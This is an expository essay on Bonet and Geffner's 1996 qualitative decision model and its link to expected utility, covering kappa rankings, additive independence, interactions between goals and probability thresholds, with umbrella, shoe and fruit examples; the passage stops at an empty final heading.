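# When expected utility allows unlikely outcomes and minor goals to be ignored

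## Expected utility and the model that simplifies it

Expected utility theory is an account of how to choose when you are unsure what your choice will lead to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes it as the orthodox view, on which you should prefer the option with the greatest expected value by your own standards. The full calculation includes every possible outcome and everything you care about. *Arguing for Decisions* (Bonet and Geffner, 1996) presents a much cruder calculation as an approximation to the full one. It drops unlikely outcomes and lets important goals override minor ones.

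The running example is a person who wants the newspaper. She can go out for it with an umbrella, go out without one, or stay at home, and it may rain. She wants the paper most of all, would rather not get wet, and mildly dislikes carrying the umbrella.

In the vocabulary of decision theory her three options are actions. Whether it rains is a state of the world, something outside her control. An action and a state together produce an outcome, such as having the newspaper, being wet and having both hands free. She gives each state a probability, a number from 0 to 1 for how confident she is that it holds. She gives each outcome a utility, a number for how much she values it. The expected utility of an action A is then

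EU(A) = Σ P(o | A) × U(o), with the sum running over all outcomes o.

Here P(o | A) is the probability that outcome o comes about if she does A, and U(o) is the utility of that outcome. In words, expected utility is the average of the utilities of an action's possible outcomes, with each outcome's probability as its weight. For going out without the umbrella the sum has two terms: the probability of rain times the utility of a wet trip, plus the probability of no rain times the utility of a dry one. Bonet and Geffner write the same quantity in two stages, because their model keeps the situation before the action apart from the situation after it:

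EU(A) = Σ P(s) × [ Σ P(s′ | s, A) × U(s′) ]

The outer sum runs over the situations s that the person might be in (rain or no rain), and the inner sum over the situations s′ that her action might produce from s.

Expected utility theory counts every possible outcome, however unlikely. A one-in-a-million catastrophe gets a weight of one in a million, and if the catastrophe is bad enough, that single term decides the choice. Minor goals count too, and can decide the choice when the larger considerations nearly cancel. Only the approximation drops terms, and dropping a term does no harm when it is negligible, meaning too small relative to the others to change which action comes out best.

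### Why the order of preference is not enough

Expected utility requires more information than a ranking of outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses its own umbrella example, in which the probability of rain is 0.6. Suppose being dry but burdened with the umbrella has utility 5, getting wet has 0, and being dry with free hands has 10. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes are still in the same order, but leaving the umbrella is now better, with an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 against 4 for taking it. Bonet and Geffner keep only an order of importance, which leaves out information that expected utility needs.

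In their 1944 book on the theory of games, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to use choices between gambles to measure how far apart outcomes are on a person's scale of preference. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam, as in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. We can offer her a gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam and adjust the odds until she is indifferent between the gamble and a certain trip to Bangkok. If she is indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is three in four, Bangkok is three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff.

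Von Neumann and Morgenstern also proved when this works in general. The person must be able to compare any two options, and her preferences must be transitive: if she ranks C at least as high as B, and B at least as high as A, she ranks C at least as high as A. Two more conditions, or axioms, complete the list:

- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her preferences, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
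- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, replacing A with B in any gamble, with the rest of the gamble unchanged, never makes it worse.

A person who meets all these conditions chooses as if she were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Strict priorities among goals conflict with one of the conditions, continuity, which implies that a small enough chance of a great loss is worth accepting for a modest gain.

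Von Neumann and Morgenstern never stated independence as an axiom, and its absence confused their readers for years. Fishburn and Wakker (1995) explain in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* that the original theory applied its mixing of probabilities to whole classes of equally good gambles rather than to single gambles, which makes sense only if independence already holds. Jacob Marschak and John Nash published the first explicit statements of the condition in 1950, and in 1952 Edmond Malinvaud explained where the original theory had assumed it.

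### The language of the 1996 model

Bonet and Geffner wanted to describe how people make simple, everyday decisions and to let computer programs make such decisions too. They thought the existing tools served neither aim well, because AI planning methods ignored uncertainty and tradeoffs, while decision theory handled both but used languages and algorithms too complex for the job. They wanted a procedure whose result a person could justify by stating the reasons for it.

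To use the 1996 model, a person specifies the facts that may or may not hold beforehand, the goals, the actions and rules for what they cause, and a rough likelihood for each fact.

A goal is a state of affairs that is either true or false in an outcome. Positive goals are the ones the decision-maker wants, and negative goals are the ones she wants to avoid. Each goal has a priority, which is its place in the order of importance. In the example, getting the newspaper is a positive goal with priority 3, getting wet is a negative goal with priority 2, and carrying the umbrella is a negative goal with priority 1. Only the order matters, so priorities of 300, 2 and 1 would give the same results.

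The rules connect actions to goals. Under one rule, for example, a person who goes out without an umbrella gets wet if it rains. Rules hold normally but allow exceptions, and when two conflict, the user can mark one as stronger. By convention, a goal counts as false unless a rule makes it true, so the user doesn't have to state that staying at home means not getting the newspaper. This also means that the negative goal "wet" can't be replaced by the positive goal "dry", because the person would then be wet by default and would need a rule to make her dry.

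Facts fall into three classes of likelihood. A fact is likely if its probability is very close to 1, unlikely if its probability is very close to 0, and plausible otherwise. Facts the user has said nothing about, such as the rain in the newspaper example, count as plausible.

### Kappa rankings

The 1996 model calculates with these three classes using a device from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. In *A General Non-Probabilistic Theory of Inductive Reasoning*, a 1988 workshop paper that went online in 2013, Spohn (2013) sought a theory of plain belief, the ordinary state of taking something to be true. Plain belief can't be equated with high probability, because someone who believes A and believes B normally believes both together, yet two claims can each have a probability above a threshold while their joint probability falls below it. It can't be equated with probability 1 either, because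 under the standard rules nothing can lower a probability of 1, and people do revise their beliefs.

Spohn's alternative, now known as a kappa ranking, gives every possible situation a whole number that measures how surprising it would be. At least one situation has rank 0, no surprise at all. A proposition takes the rank of the least surprising situation in which it is true. From this follows the minimum rule:

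κ(A or B) = the smaller of κ(A) and κ(B)

For two things happening together, ranks add:

κ(A and B) = κ(A) + κ(B given A)

A proposition and its negation cannot both have a rank above 0, because one of them must be true in the unsurprising situation. To believe A is to find not-A surprising, which *Ranking Theory* (Kern-Isberner, Skovgaard-Olsen and Spohn, 2021) calls disbelieving not-A. If A and not-A both have rank 0, the person believes neither.

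These rules resemble the rules of probability, with sums replaced by minimums and products by sums, and Spohn proved that the two are mathematically related. Rank n can be read as a probability of about a small number raised to the power n. Giang and Shenoy (2013), in *A Qualitative Linear Utility Theory for Spohn's Theory of Epistemic Beliefs*, give a simpler version in which the rank is the number of zeros straight after the decimal point. A probability of 0.325 has rank 0, and 0.05 has rank 1. This explains the minimum rule, because adding a much smaller probability to a larger one rarely changes the larger one's rank. For example, the sum of 0.3 and 0.004 is 0.304, which still has rank 0.

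With ordinary probabilities, though, the minimum rule can fail. If two dangers cannot both happen and each has a probability of 0.06, each has rank 1, so the rule also assigns rank 1 to the event that either happens. But the probability of that event is 0.12, which has rank 0. Spohn's theorem avoids the problem by making the small number infinitesimal, smaller than every ordinary positive fraction. In a kappa ranking, therefore, no finite number of unlikely possibilities adds up to a plausible one, and anyone who applies the ranking to real probabilities makes the same assumption about them.

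Spohn thought that experts who have only their own judgement to go on may find it easier to supply coarse ranks than probabilities. But he did not see how to handle statistical data with ranks, because relative frequencies are so closely tied to probabilities.

The 1996 model uses very little of this formalism. It gives an unlikely fact kappa rank 1 and gives likely and plausible facts rank 0. A fact is likely, rather than merely plausible, if its negation has rank 1. On the decimal reading, a 30 per cent chance of rain would be plausible and a 5 per cent chance unlikely, although Bonet and Geffner set no numerical boundaries. They also assume that the facts are independent, so the rank of a situation is the sum of its facts' ranks.

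### From ranks to a choice

The kappa rank of a goal x under an action A comes from the minimum rule. For each situation s that might hold beforehand, add the surprise of s to the surprise of x given s and A, then take the smallest total:

κ(x under A) = the minimum over s of [ κ(s) + κ(x given s and A) ]

This corresponds to calculating a goal's probability by adding up its probability in each situation. The model then compares the surprise of x being true with the surprise of x being false, and keeps only the sign of the difference. This gives a second kind of rank, which measures how well an action serves a goal. An action has rank +1 on a goal if the goal is likely to turn out the right way, which means true for a positive goal and false for a negative one. It has rank −1 if the goal is likely to turn out the wrong way, and 0 if both outcomes are plausible.

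One example is going out without the umbrella when the goal is not to get wet. Rain is plausible, so rain and no rain both have kappa rank 0. If it rains, getting wet has rank 0 and staying dry has rank 1; if it does not, the ranks are reversed. The overall rank of getting wet is therefore the smaller of 0 + 0 and 0 + 1, and that of staying dry is the smaller of 0 + 1 and 0 + 0. Both are 0, so neither outcome would be a surprise, and the action's rank on this goal is 0. Bonet and Geffner give the full set of ranks as follows.

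| Action | Newspaper (wanted, priority 3) | Wet (unwanted, priority 2) | Carrying umbrella (unwanted, priority 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go without umbrella | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Go with umbrella | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −1 | +1 | +1 |

The model compares actions lexicographically, the way a dictionary orders words, starting with the most important goal and moving to the next only to break a tie. Staying at home scores lowest on the newspaper, so it is ruled out despite its perfect scores on the other two goals. The two remaining actions tie on the newspaper. On getting wet, taking the umbrella scores +1 and the other action scores 0, so taking the umbrella is the best choice and the last column isn't needed.

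If rain is unlikely, its kappa rank rises to 1. Without the umbrella, getting wet then has rank 1, the smaller of 1 + 0 and 0 + 1, while staying dry has rank 0. Getting wet would now be a surprise, so the 0 in the first row of the table becomes +1. Going out without the umbrella therefore ties with carrying it on staying dry, because the model treats a small chance of getting wet as no chance. The two options also tie on the newspaper, so the least important goal decides between them, and going without the umbrella wins by +1 to −1.

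The paper's other examples depend on the same two features. In one, a student chooses between studying for an exam and going to the beach. Passing matters more than a good day at the beach, rain is unlikely, and it is plausible but not likely that the student will grasp the material. Studying has rank 0 on passing, and the beach has rank −1 because going there does nothing to bring about a pass. Studying is therefore the better choice, even though passing is uncertain and a good day at the beach is almost assured. In another example, a person wonders whether to approach an unfamiliar dog out of curiosity. As long as it is plausible that the dog is aggressive, the more important goal of not getting hurt rules out approaching it. Once observations make aggression unlikely, both actions have rank +1 on not getting hurt, so the choice depends on the lesser goal of satisfying curiosity.

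The 1996 model turns to lesser goals when actions tie on the more important ones. *Using arguments for making decisions* (2012), a later paper on a rival approach, understates this. It describes the model as favoring decisions that satisfy the most important goals, and offers as a refinement that other goals should count when several decisions do so. The model has serious trouble only with goals of equal priority. If one action is better on the first of two equally important goals and the other action is better on the second, neither action beats the other, and no lesser goal can break the deadlock. Bonet and Geffner suggest extending the model with some form of weighted addition for such cases.

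Besides the ranks, the paper gives a procedure that works directly on the rules by comparing reasons. A goal provides a strong reason for or against an action if the action is likely to make the goal true, a weak reason if that is only plausible, and an empty reason otherwise. The procedure compares the reasons at each priority level, starting from the top. Its worst-case running time is moderate, growing with the square of the number of actions times the number of rules. It agrees with the ranks as long as no rule has a "not" among its conditions. When a rule does, the procedure can go wrong because it does not reason by cases. For example, if one rule makes a goal true when it rains and another makes it true when it does not, the goal is certain to come true, but the procedure finds only two plausible routes to it and counts a weak reason. In discussing the newspaper case, the paper inconsistently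 calls the reason that getting wet provides against leaving the umbrella weak at first and strong later. Under the ranks, it is weak when rain is plausible.

### The two assumptions

To make the link to expected utility, Bonet and Geffner further suppose that the utility of an outcome is a sum of separate amounts, one for each goal, so expected utility is also a sum over goals. They then state two assumptions about which terms in that sum are negligible. The first is that "unlikely scenarios are ignored", meaning that a term is negligible beside another with a far larger probability. The second is that "low priority goals are traded by higher priority goals", meaning that a lesser goal is given up for a more important one because far more utility is at stake in the more important one.

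The two assumptions conflict when a very important goal is very unlikely to be achieved. The first implies that the goal's term in the sum should vanish, and the second that it should dominate. In such cases, the 1996 model always drops the unlikely term, however much is at stake.

The model's inventors wrote that it "is no substitute for Decision Theory" and recommended it for decisions that people find easy to explain. They added that ignoring unlikely possibilities is "not always a reasonable thing to do", and gave the example of a patient with a fatal disease whose only treatment is unpleasant and unlikely to work. Because the model ignores the small chance that the treatment will work, it ranks doing nothing as the best option.

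## When expected utility becomes a sum over goals

Bonet and Geffner tie their model to expected utility with a single equation, number 11 in their paper. It adds up goals instead of outcomes:

EU(A) = Σ U_x × P_A(x), with the sum running over all goals x.

Here U_x is the fixed amount that goal x contributes to utility when x is true. It is positive for a goal the person wants and negative for one she wants to avoid. P_A(x) is the probability that x turns out true if she does A. Bonet and Geffner give the equation without deriving it. The derivation takes a few lines and shows what they had to assume.

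### The derivation

We start with expected utility as a sum over outcomes. Here s′ is an outcome, and P_A(s′) is its probability under action A, added up over all the situations the person might start from:

EU(A) = Σ_s′ P_A(s′) × U(s′)

So far this holds for any utility function. The assumption about goals comes in now: an outcome's utility is the sum of the amounts U_x for the goals that are true in it, and a false goal adds zero. Let T(x, s′) be 1 if goal x is true in outcome s′ and 0 if it is false. Then

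U(s′) = Σ_x U_x × T(x, s′)

Substituting this into the first formula gives

EU(A) = Σ_s′ P_A(s′) × Σ_x U_x × T(x, s′)

The order of addition makes no difference to a finite sum, so we can take the goals one at a time and run through the outcomes for each:

EU(A) = Σ_x U_x × ( Σ_s′ P_A(s′) × T(x, s′) )

The factor T removes every outcome in which x is false, so the brackets contain only the total probability of the outcomes in which x is true. This probability is P_A(x), which gives equation 11.

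Suppose the person in the running example values the newspaper at 10, getting wet at −6 and carrying the umbrella at −1, and the probability of rain is 0.3. If she goes out without the umbrella, she gets the newspaper and either gets wet, for a total of 10 − 6 = 4, or stays dry, for a total of 10. Adding over outcomes gives 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 10 = 8.2. Adding over goals gives 10 × 1 − 6 × 0.3 − 1 × 0, which is also 8.2. Going out with the umbrella is worth 10 − 1 = 9 and staying at home is worth 0, so she should take the umbrella.

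Giving a false goal zero utility doesn't change which action is best. Suppose being dry were worth 2 to her and getting wet −6. If p is her probability of getting wet, these contribute 2 × (1 − p) − 6 × p = 2 − 8p to her expected utility. The 2 is the same for every action, so she can leave it out and count getting wet as −8.

### Only marginal probabilities matter

P_A(x) is the marginal probability that A makes x true, whatever happens to the other goals. Equation 11 contains no other probabilities, and its derivation doesn't assume that the goals come true independently, so they can be correlated in any way.

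For example, suppose the newsagent closes on 30 per cent of days and our person goes out without her umbrella. If the shop closes exactly when it rains, she is wet without a newspaper with probability 0.3 and dry with one with probability 0.7, so her expected utility is 0.3 × (−6) + 0.7 × 10 = 5.2. If the closures are independent of the weather, there are four possible outcomes, and her expected utility is 0.21 × 4 + 0.09 × (−6) + 0.49 × 10 + 0.21 × 0, which is again 5.2. Equation 11 gives the same figure as 10 × 0.7 − 6 × 0.3.

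Writing expected utility as a sum over goals saves a great deal of work. Without such a sum, one has to consider every possible outcome separately, as Bacchus and Grove (2013) point out in *Graphical models for preference and utility*, a 1995 conference paper that later went online. Ten true-or-false goals can combine into 1,024 outcomes, but equation 11 needs only ten marginal probabilities.

An additive utility function also justifies comparing actions goal by goal, as the 1996 model does. In their 1997 conference paper *Problem-Focused Incremental Elicitation of Multi-Attribute Utility Models*, Ha and Haddawy (2013) prove that under such a function, an action that does at least as well as another on each goal taken separately is at least as good overall, so the comparison doesn't require knowing the goals' weights.

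U_x measures what a goal contributes while everything else stays the same. This can differ from how glad or sorry the person would be to learn that the goal will come true. If the newsagent closes whenever it rains, learning that she will get wet is worse than −6, because it also means she won't get a newspaper. But the equation already has a term for the newspaper, so including that loss in the term for getting wet would count it twice.

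Double counting can also come from the list of goals. *Separability*, a chapter of the online textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, compares a small, expensive flat in the centre with a larger, cheaper one in the suburbs. Scores for location, size and cost add up to −2 for the central flat and 0 for the suburban one. If you also list the short commute and the later mornings as separate advantages of the centre, with matching disadvantages for the suburbs, the ranking reverses, with 0 for the central flat and −2 for the suburban one.

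### Two kinds of addition

Expected utility always adds over outcomes. The independence axiom justifies this by letting us value each possible outcome of a gamble without regard to the others. Von Neumann and Morgenstern gave the underlying reason, which is that the outcomes are mutually exclusive. If a coin toss decides whether you get a left shoe or a right shoe, you never have both, so neither can make the other more useful. Fishburn and Wakker quote the economist Paul Samuelson, who doubted the axiom before 1950 and accepted it after "much brooding" over the words "mutually-exclusive".

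This reasoning doesn't justify adding over goals, because several goals can be true in the same outcome. A left shoe, for example, is worth more if you also have the right one. Fishburn and Wakker note that Irving Fisher recognised in 1892, long before von Neumann and Morgenstern published their theory, that such effects can rule out an additive utility function for goods. A person can therefore satisfy all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and still have a utility function for which equation 11 is false.

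She must also satisfy additive independence, which requires her to be indifferent between any two gambles that give each goal the same marginal probability, however the goals are combined. In *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets* (1965), Peter Fishburn defined independence through indifference between special pairs of gambles and proved that utility is then additive. His proof doesn't require utility to be continuous or restrict what the attributes are, so it covers true-or-false goals. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* states the condition in terms of marginal probabilities, and many later papers cite the book for it.

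The theorem holds in both directions. If utility is additive, equation 11 shows that expected utility depends only on the marginal probabilities, so two gambles with the same marginals must be equally good. To go the other way, take two goals, x and y, and compare two gambles. One gives both goals or neither, at even odds. The other gives exactly one goal, with an even chance of x or y. Each goal has a probability of one half in both gambles, so additive independence requires

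½ U(both) + ½ U(neither) = ½ U(x only) + ½ U(y only)

The zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary, so we can set U(neither) to 0. Doubling both sides then gives U(both) = U(x only) + U(y only), so utility is additive for two goals. With more goals, we can make the same comparison between x and any combination of the others. Achieving x therefore adds the same amount whichever other goals are achieved, and we can split off one goal after another until utility is a sum over all the goals.

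Abdellaoui and Gonzales (2013), in *Multiattribute Utility Theory*, suggest using this even-odds comparison as a practical test, repeated at several levels when an attribute can take many values. Shoham's 1997 paper, *Conditional Utility, Utility Independence, and Utility Networks* (Shoham, 2013), studied the same kind of utility function as the 1996 model, which adds a fixed amount for each true goal and nothing for a false one. Additive independence is enough for such a function to represent preferences when goals are simply true or false, because any additive function then differs from Shoham's form only by a constant. Shoham had suspected that preferences would also have to meet a further, less tidy requirement.

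### Shoes and fruit

Shoes fail the even-odds test. Suppose a single shoe, left or right, is worth 1 to you, and a pair is worth 10. The pair is worth 8 more than the two shoes separately, so utility has an interaction term of +8 that applies only when you have both. Goods like these are called complements. Suppose one gamble gives you both shoes or neither, at even odds, and another gives you exactly one shoe, equally likely to be left or right. Both gambles give you a 50 per cent chance of getting each shoe, but the first is worth ½ × 10 = 5 and the second is worth 1.

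Substitutes fail the test in the opposite direction. Suppose an apple or a pear alone is worth 4 to you, but both together are worth only 5, because you are less hungry after eating one. The interaction term is then −3, and you would rather have one fruit for certain. The table compares the results with those for an additive utility function, which has no interaction term.

| Utility function | One alone | Both together | Gamble: both or neither | Gamble: exactly one |
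|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoes, additive | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Shoes, interaction +8 | 1 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Fruit, additive | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Fruit, interaction −3 | 4 | 5 | 2.5 | 4 |

The gap between the two gambles is always half the interaction term. It is 4 for the shoes and −1.5 for the fruit.

The same two things can be complements in one setting and substitutes in another. *Factored Utility*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, gives the example of two outings on the same day. They are substitutes for a traveller who would enjoy one but not two. But if both are far away and close to each other, they may be complements, because the long journey may be worth making only to do both.

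Additive independence can fail even when a person wants each goal regardless of the other. In an example from Bacchus and Grove, being healthy and wealthy has utility 5, being only healthy 2, being only wealthy 1, and being neither 0. This person always prefers health to sickness and wealth to poverty. But her expected utility is 2 if all four combinations are equally likely and 2.5 if she has even odds of both or neither, even though health and wealth each have a probability of one half in both cases. Shoham notes that changing the 5 to a 3 makes the utility function additive, with 2 for health and 1 for wealth.

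The 1996 model treats the two shoe gambles as tied, although one is worth five times as much as the other. Each shoe is plausible in both gambles, so both gambles have rank 0 on the left shoe and rank 0 on the right.

### Compound goals

One remedy is to make the interaction a goal in its own right. The utility of the shoes is 1 for a left shoe, plus 1 for a right shoe, plus 8 for having the pair. If we count the pair as a third goal, the derivation of equation 11 works as before:

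EU(A) = 1 × P_A(left) + 1 × P_A(right) + 8 × P_A(left and right)

The formula is still a sum over goals, but we now need the probability of getting both shoes, which we cannot calculate from the probabilities of getting each shoe.

Uckelman, Chevaleyre and colleagues (2009) analyse a family of languages built on this idea in *Representing Utility Functions via Weighted Goals*. The user writes goals as logical formulas and gives each a weight, and the utility of an outcome is the sum of the weights of the formulas true in it. If the formulas can only be single facts or their negations, the language can express additive utility functions and no others. If they can also join facts with "and", it can express every utility function over true-or-false facts. Each function then has exactly one set of weights, provided the formulas contain no negations. To find the weight of a combination, we take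 the utility of having exactly those things and subtract the weights of all the smaller combinations within it. For the pair of shoes this is 10 − 1 − 1 = 8.

So equation 11 can hold for anyone with a utility function over such facts, if the list of goals is long enough. Ten basic goals have 1,023 possible combinations, counting the single goals. If goals interact only in pairs, 55 weights are enough. Shoham observes that we can rebuild any utility function from separate factors, but that in the worst case their number grows in proportion to the number of outcomes. Shoham also concedes that the factors might not correspond to anything intuitive, which would be a serious drawback for a model meant to produce decisions that people can explain.

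A good choice of formulas can help with this. If we use only "and", the fruit example needs a weight of −3 on having both an apple and a pear, as if having both were something to avoid. If we also allow "or", we can give a weight of 4 to having at least one fruit and 1 to having both. The utilities are the same, and a person might actually give these reasons.

Compound goals also work in the 1996 model. If we add "a pair of shoes" to the list of goals, the both-or-neither gamble has rank 0 on that goal, because a pair is plausible. The single-shoe gamble has rank −1, because it cannot produce a pair. This correctly breaks the tie in favor of the both-or-neither gamble. In the newspaper example, a user worried about rain ruining the paper could add "soaked newspaper" as a goal to avoid. But the user has to think of the interaction, because the model has no way to detect that one is missing.

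### Sums over groups of goals

Goals often interact only within small groups. Suppose that good health makes both a garden and a piano more valuable to someone, while the garden and the piano have no effect on each other's value. Her utility is then a sum of two terms, one that depends on health and the garden and one that depends on health and the piano:

U = f(health, garden) + g(health, piano)

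To calculate her expected utility, we need the joint probabilities of health and the garden, and those of health and the piano, but not the joint probabilities of all three.

In this example, the garden and the piano are conditionally additively independent given health. Once her health is fixed, whether good or bad, she passes the even-odds test for gambles over the other two goals. Bacchus and Grove show that we can record all such facts about a person in a diagram. Each goal is a point, and we draw a line between two goals unless they are additively independent once all the others are fixed. The terms of the sum correspond to the largest groups in which every goal has a line to every other. Here the groups are health with the garden, and health with the piano.

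The diagram can miss useful structure. Suppose three goals interact in pairs, but the three together have no effect beyond that of the pairs. The diagram then links every goal to every other and shows one group of three, although utility could be written as a sum of three terms, one for each pair. To cover such cases, Bacchus and Grove define generalized additive independence, which means being indifferent between any two gambles that give each group of goals the same joint probabilities, where the groups may overlap. They prove that this condition holds exactly when utility is a sum with one term for each group. They had not seen the condition stated before, though *Directed expected utility networks* (2016) credits the extension to overlapping groups to a 1967 paper by Fishburn and to work from 2005.

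*Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* notes that the numbers for such a sum are harder to find than those for an additive function, because one goal can appear in several terms. For example, we could move part of the value of health from the term it shares with the garden to the term it shares with the piano without changing any total. A careless split can even make a good thing lower the value of one term. But *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models* (2016) proves that when attributes interact at most in pairs, utility can always be split into terms that never fall as an attribute improves.

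### Multiplying instead of adding

Another way to handle interactions is to use a product. This requires mutual utility independence: for every group of goals, the person's preferences between gambles over that group do not depend on which of the other goals are true. Her utility is then either additive or multiplicative. Abdellaoui and Gonzales give the formula for two attributes, which in our notation says that having both goals is worth

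U(both) = U_x + U_y + k × U_x × U_y

The constant k is positive for complements, negative for substitutes and zero when utility is additive. For the shoes k is 8, since 1 + 1 + 8 × 1 × 1 = 10, and for the fruit it is −3/16. The formula is called multiplicative because we can rewrite it as a product, 1 + k × U(both) = (1 + k × U_x) × (1 + k × U_y). For the shoes, both sides are 81. With more than two goals there are more factors but still only one k, so a person needs to supply only one more number than for an additive function. But a single k works only if all the interactions follow the same pattern. If we know only that each single goal is utility independent of the rest, every combination of goals may need its own constant.

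A multiplicative function is compact, but it doesn't restore equation 11. Its expected value depends on how often goals come true together, so marginal probabilities are enough only if the goals are probabilistically independent. Ha and Haddawy prove that, in that case, an action that does better on every goal is again better overall. Without independence, an action can do better on every goal and still be worse overall. In their example, overall utility is the product of the scores on two attributes. The first plan scores 1 on one attribute and 0 on the other, and each attribute is equally likely to get the 1. The second plan does the same half the time and otherwise scores 1/3 on both. The first plan has the higher average on each attribute (1/2 against 5/12), but its expected utility is 0 because one of its scores is always 0. The second plan's expected utility is 1/18.

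In the 1999 paper *Expected Utility Networks*, La Mura and Shoham (2013) propose defining independence by ratios of utilities. If being neither healthy nor wealthy has utility 1, being only wealthy 2, being only healthy 3 and being both 6, then health triples utility with or without wealth. They count this as independence, although it fails the additive test because 6 + 1 is not 3 + 2. Changing the 6 to a 4 makes the function additive, but health then triples utility without wealth and only doubles it with wealth. But ratios depend on the zero point of the scale, which von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms leave open, so La Mura and Shoham have to fix a scale by convention.

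One argument favours addition over multiplication. In the multiplicative formula, gaining x when y is already true changes utility by U_x × (1 + k × U_y). If k is negative and U_y is large enough, the bracket is negative, so gaining something good lowers utility. Fishburn and Keeney (1975), in *Generalized Utility Independence and Some Implications*, show that if utility has no upper or lower limit, either such reversals occur or the additive form must hold. But a finite list of true-or-false goals puts limits on utility, so this is no reason to expect additivity in the 1996 model.

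### Why choices without risk are not enough

Sure outcomes are easier to think about than gambles, but asking people about them only tests whether a function that adds up a separate amount for each attribute can represent their ranking of sure outcomes. In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu proved that such a function exists if there are at least three attributes, the ranking is strongly separable, and some technical conditions hold. In a strongly separable ranking, when two outcomes agree on some attributes, the choice between them doesn't depend on what those shared values are. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates a violation with someone who prefers a larger central flat to a smaller one by the beach when both cost £500, but prefers the beach flat when both cost £400.

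An additive function of this kind is called a value function. It only has to rank sure outcomes correctly, so any transformation of it that preserves the ranking works equally well. Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, describe a person who values a life by multiplying its quality, the square root of its length and an amount that depends on consumption. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum and leaves the ranking unchanged.

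The product and its logarithm rank sure outcomes identically but can rank gambles differently. Hold consumption fixed, and suppose that quality can be 1 or 0.5 and length 16 years or 4. The product is then 4 for a long life of high quality, 1 for a short life of low quality, and 2 for each of the other two lives. A gamble with even odds of the best and worst lives has an expected product of 2.5, while one with even odds of the other two has an expected product of 2. Both gambles have the same marginal probabilities for quality and length. On the logarithmic scale (to base 2), the four lives have values of 2, 0, 1 and 1, so each gamble has an expected value of 1. Someone whose utility is the product therefore prefers the first gamble, while someone whose utility is the logarithm is indifferent. Only the second person's preferences satisfy additive independence.

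Smith and Dyer warn about a method analysts often use to measure the separate amounts, which is to ask people which level of an attribute lies halfway in value between two others. For quality between 0.2 and 1, the person in their example would naturally answer 0.6. The correct midpoint for the additive function is about 0.45, which an analyst can find by asking her how many years of life she would give up for each improvement. An analyst who adds up amounts based on the natural answers can rank even sure outcomes wrongly.

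The priorities in the 1996 model also describe an order of sure outcomes. Ignoring the umbrella, the person might rank the outcomes, from best to worst, as dry with the newspaper, wet with it, dry without it, and wet without it. Utilities of 4, 2, 0 and −2 fit this order and are additive, with 4 for the newspaper and −2 for getting wet. Utilities of 4, 1, 0 and −1 also fit, but now getting wet lowers her utility by 3 if she has a newspaper, because the rain soaks it too, and by only 1 if she doesn't. Her priorities are the same in both cases, but equation 11, with the newspaper and getting wet as its only goals, holds only in the first.

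## When dropping terms leaves the best action unchanged

Bonet and Geffner write their two assumptions with the sign for "much greater than" and give no figures. To find out how much greater the gaps have to be, we can put numbers on the newspaper example. Suppose the newspaper is worth 100 to our person, getting wet −10 and carrying the umbrella −1, and she is certain to get the newspaper if she goes out. If the probability of rain is p, equation 11 gives

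EU(without umbrella) = 100 − 10p

EU(with umbrella) = 100 − 1 = 99

Taking the umbrella is better when 10p is more than 1, that is, when the probability of rain is above 10 per cent. The newspaper's value doesn't affect this threshold, because she gets the newspaper either way. Staying at home is worth 0, so it is never the best option.

In the 1996 model, the agent takes the umbrella if rain is plausible or likely and leaves it if rain is unlikely. To match expected utility, "unlikely" must mean below 10 per cent, the ratio of the two minor utilities. Weather forecasters have long known this ratio. Howard, Klockow-McClain and colleagues (2021), in *Firm Behavior in the Face of Severe Weather*, trace it to a rule that Thompson published in 1952: take protective action if the probability of bad weather exceeds the cost of protection divided by the loss it prevents. Murphy extended the rule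 in 1976 to protection that only reduces the loss. For example, if the umbrella prevented only 8 of the 10 units of harm, it would be worth carrying when the chance of rain was above 1/8, or 12.5 per cent.

The threshold depends on what is at stake. Suppose the person is on her way to a job interview, and getting wet would be worth −100 to her. She should now take the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 1 per cent. At 5 per cent, taking it is worth 99 and leaving it is worth 100 − 5 = 95. If 5 per cent counts as unlikely, she leaves the umbrella at home under the 1996 model. (Getting wet now matters as much as the newspaper. Raising the newspaper's value to 1,000 would restore the order of priorities without changing the comparison, because it adds 900 to both options.) She could avoid the mistake by classing a 5 per cent chance as plausible. But to know that she should, she would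 have to judge how much worse getting wet is than carrying an umbrella, and the model is meant to work with only their order.

Following the model can also make her too cautious. If she is wearing old clothes and getting wet lowers her utility by only 2, the umbrella is worth taking only when rain is more likely than not. Rain still counts as plausible at a 30 per cent chance, so under the model she takes the umbrella, although the expected utility is 99.4 for leaving it and 99 for taking it.

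No single boundary for "unlikely" will suit everyone. Howard's team surveyed nearly 500 firms in and near Dallas–Fort Worth about how they would respond to tornado forecasts. The share that would take costly protective action was 19 per cent at a 25 per cent probability of a tornado, 51 per cent at a 50 per cent probability, and 64 per cent at a 75 per cent probability. Medicine sometimes uses fixed classes anyway. Many guidelines classify a patient's five-year risk of another blood clot as high above 30 per cent, intermediate at 15 per cent and low at 3 per cent or less. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) say the origin of these figures is unclear, and instead calculate thresholds from the benefits and harms of treatment.

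### A condition for agreement

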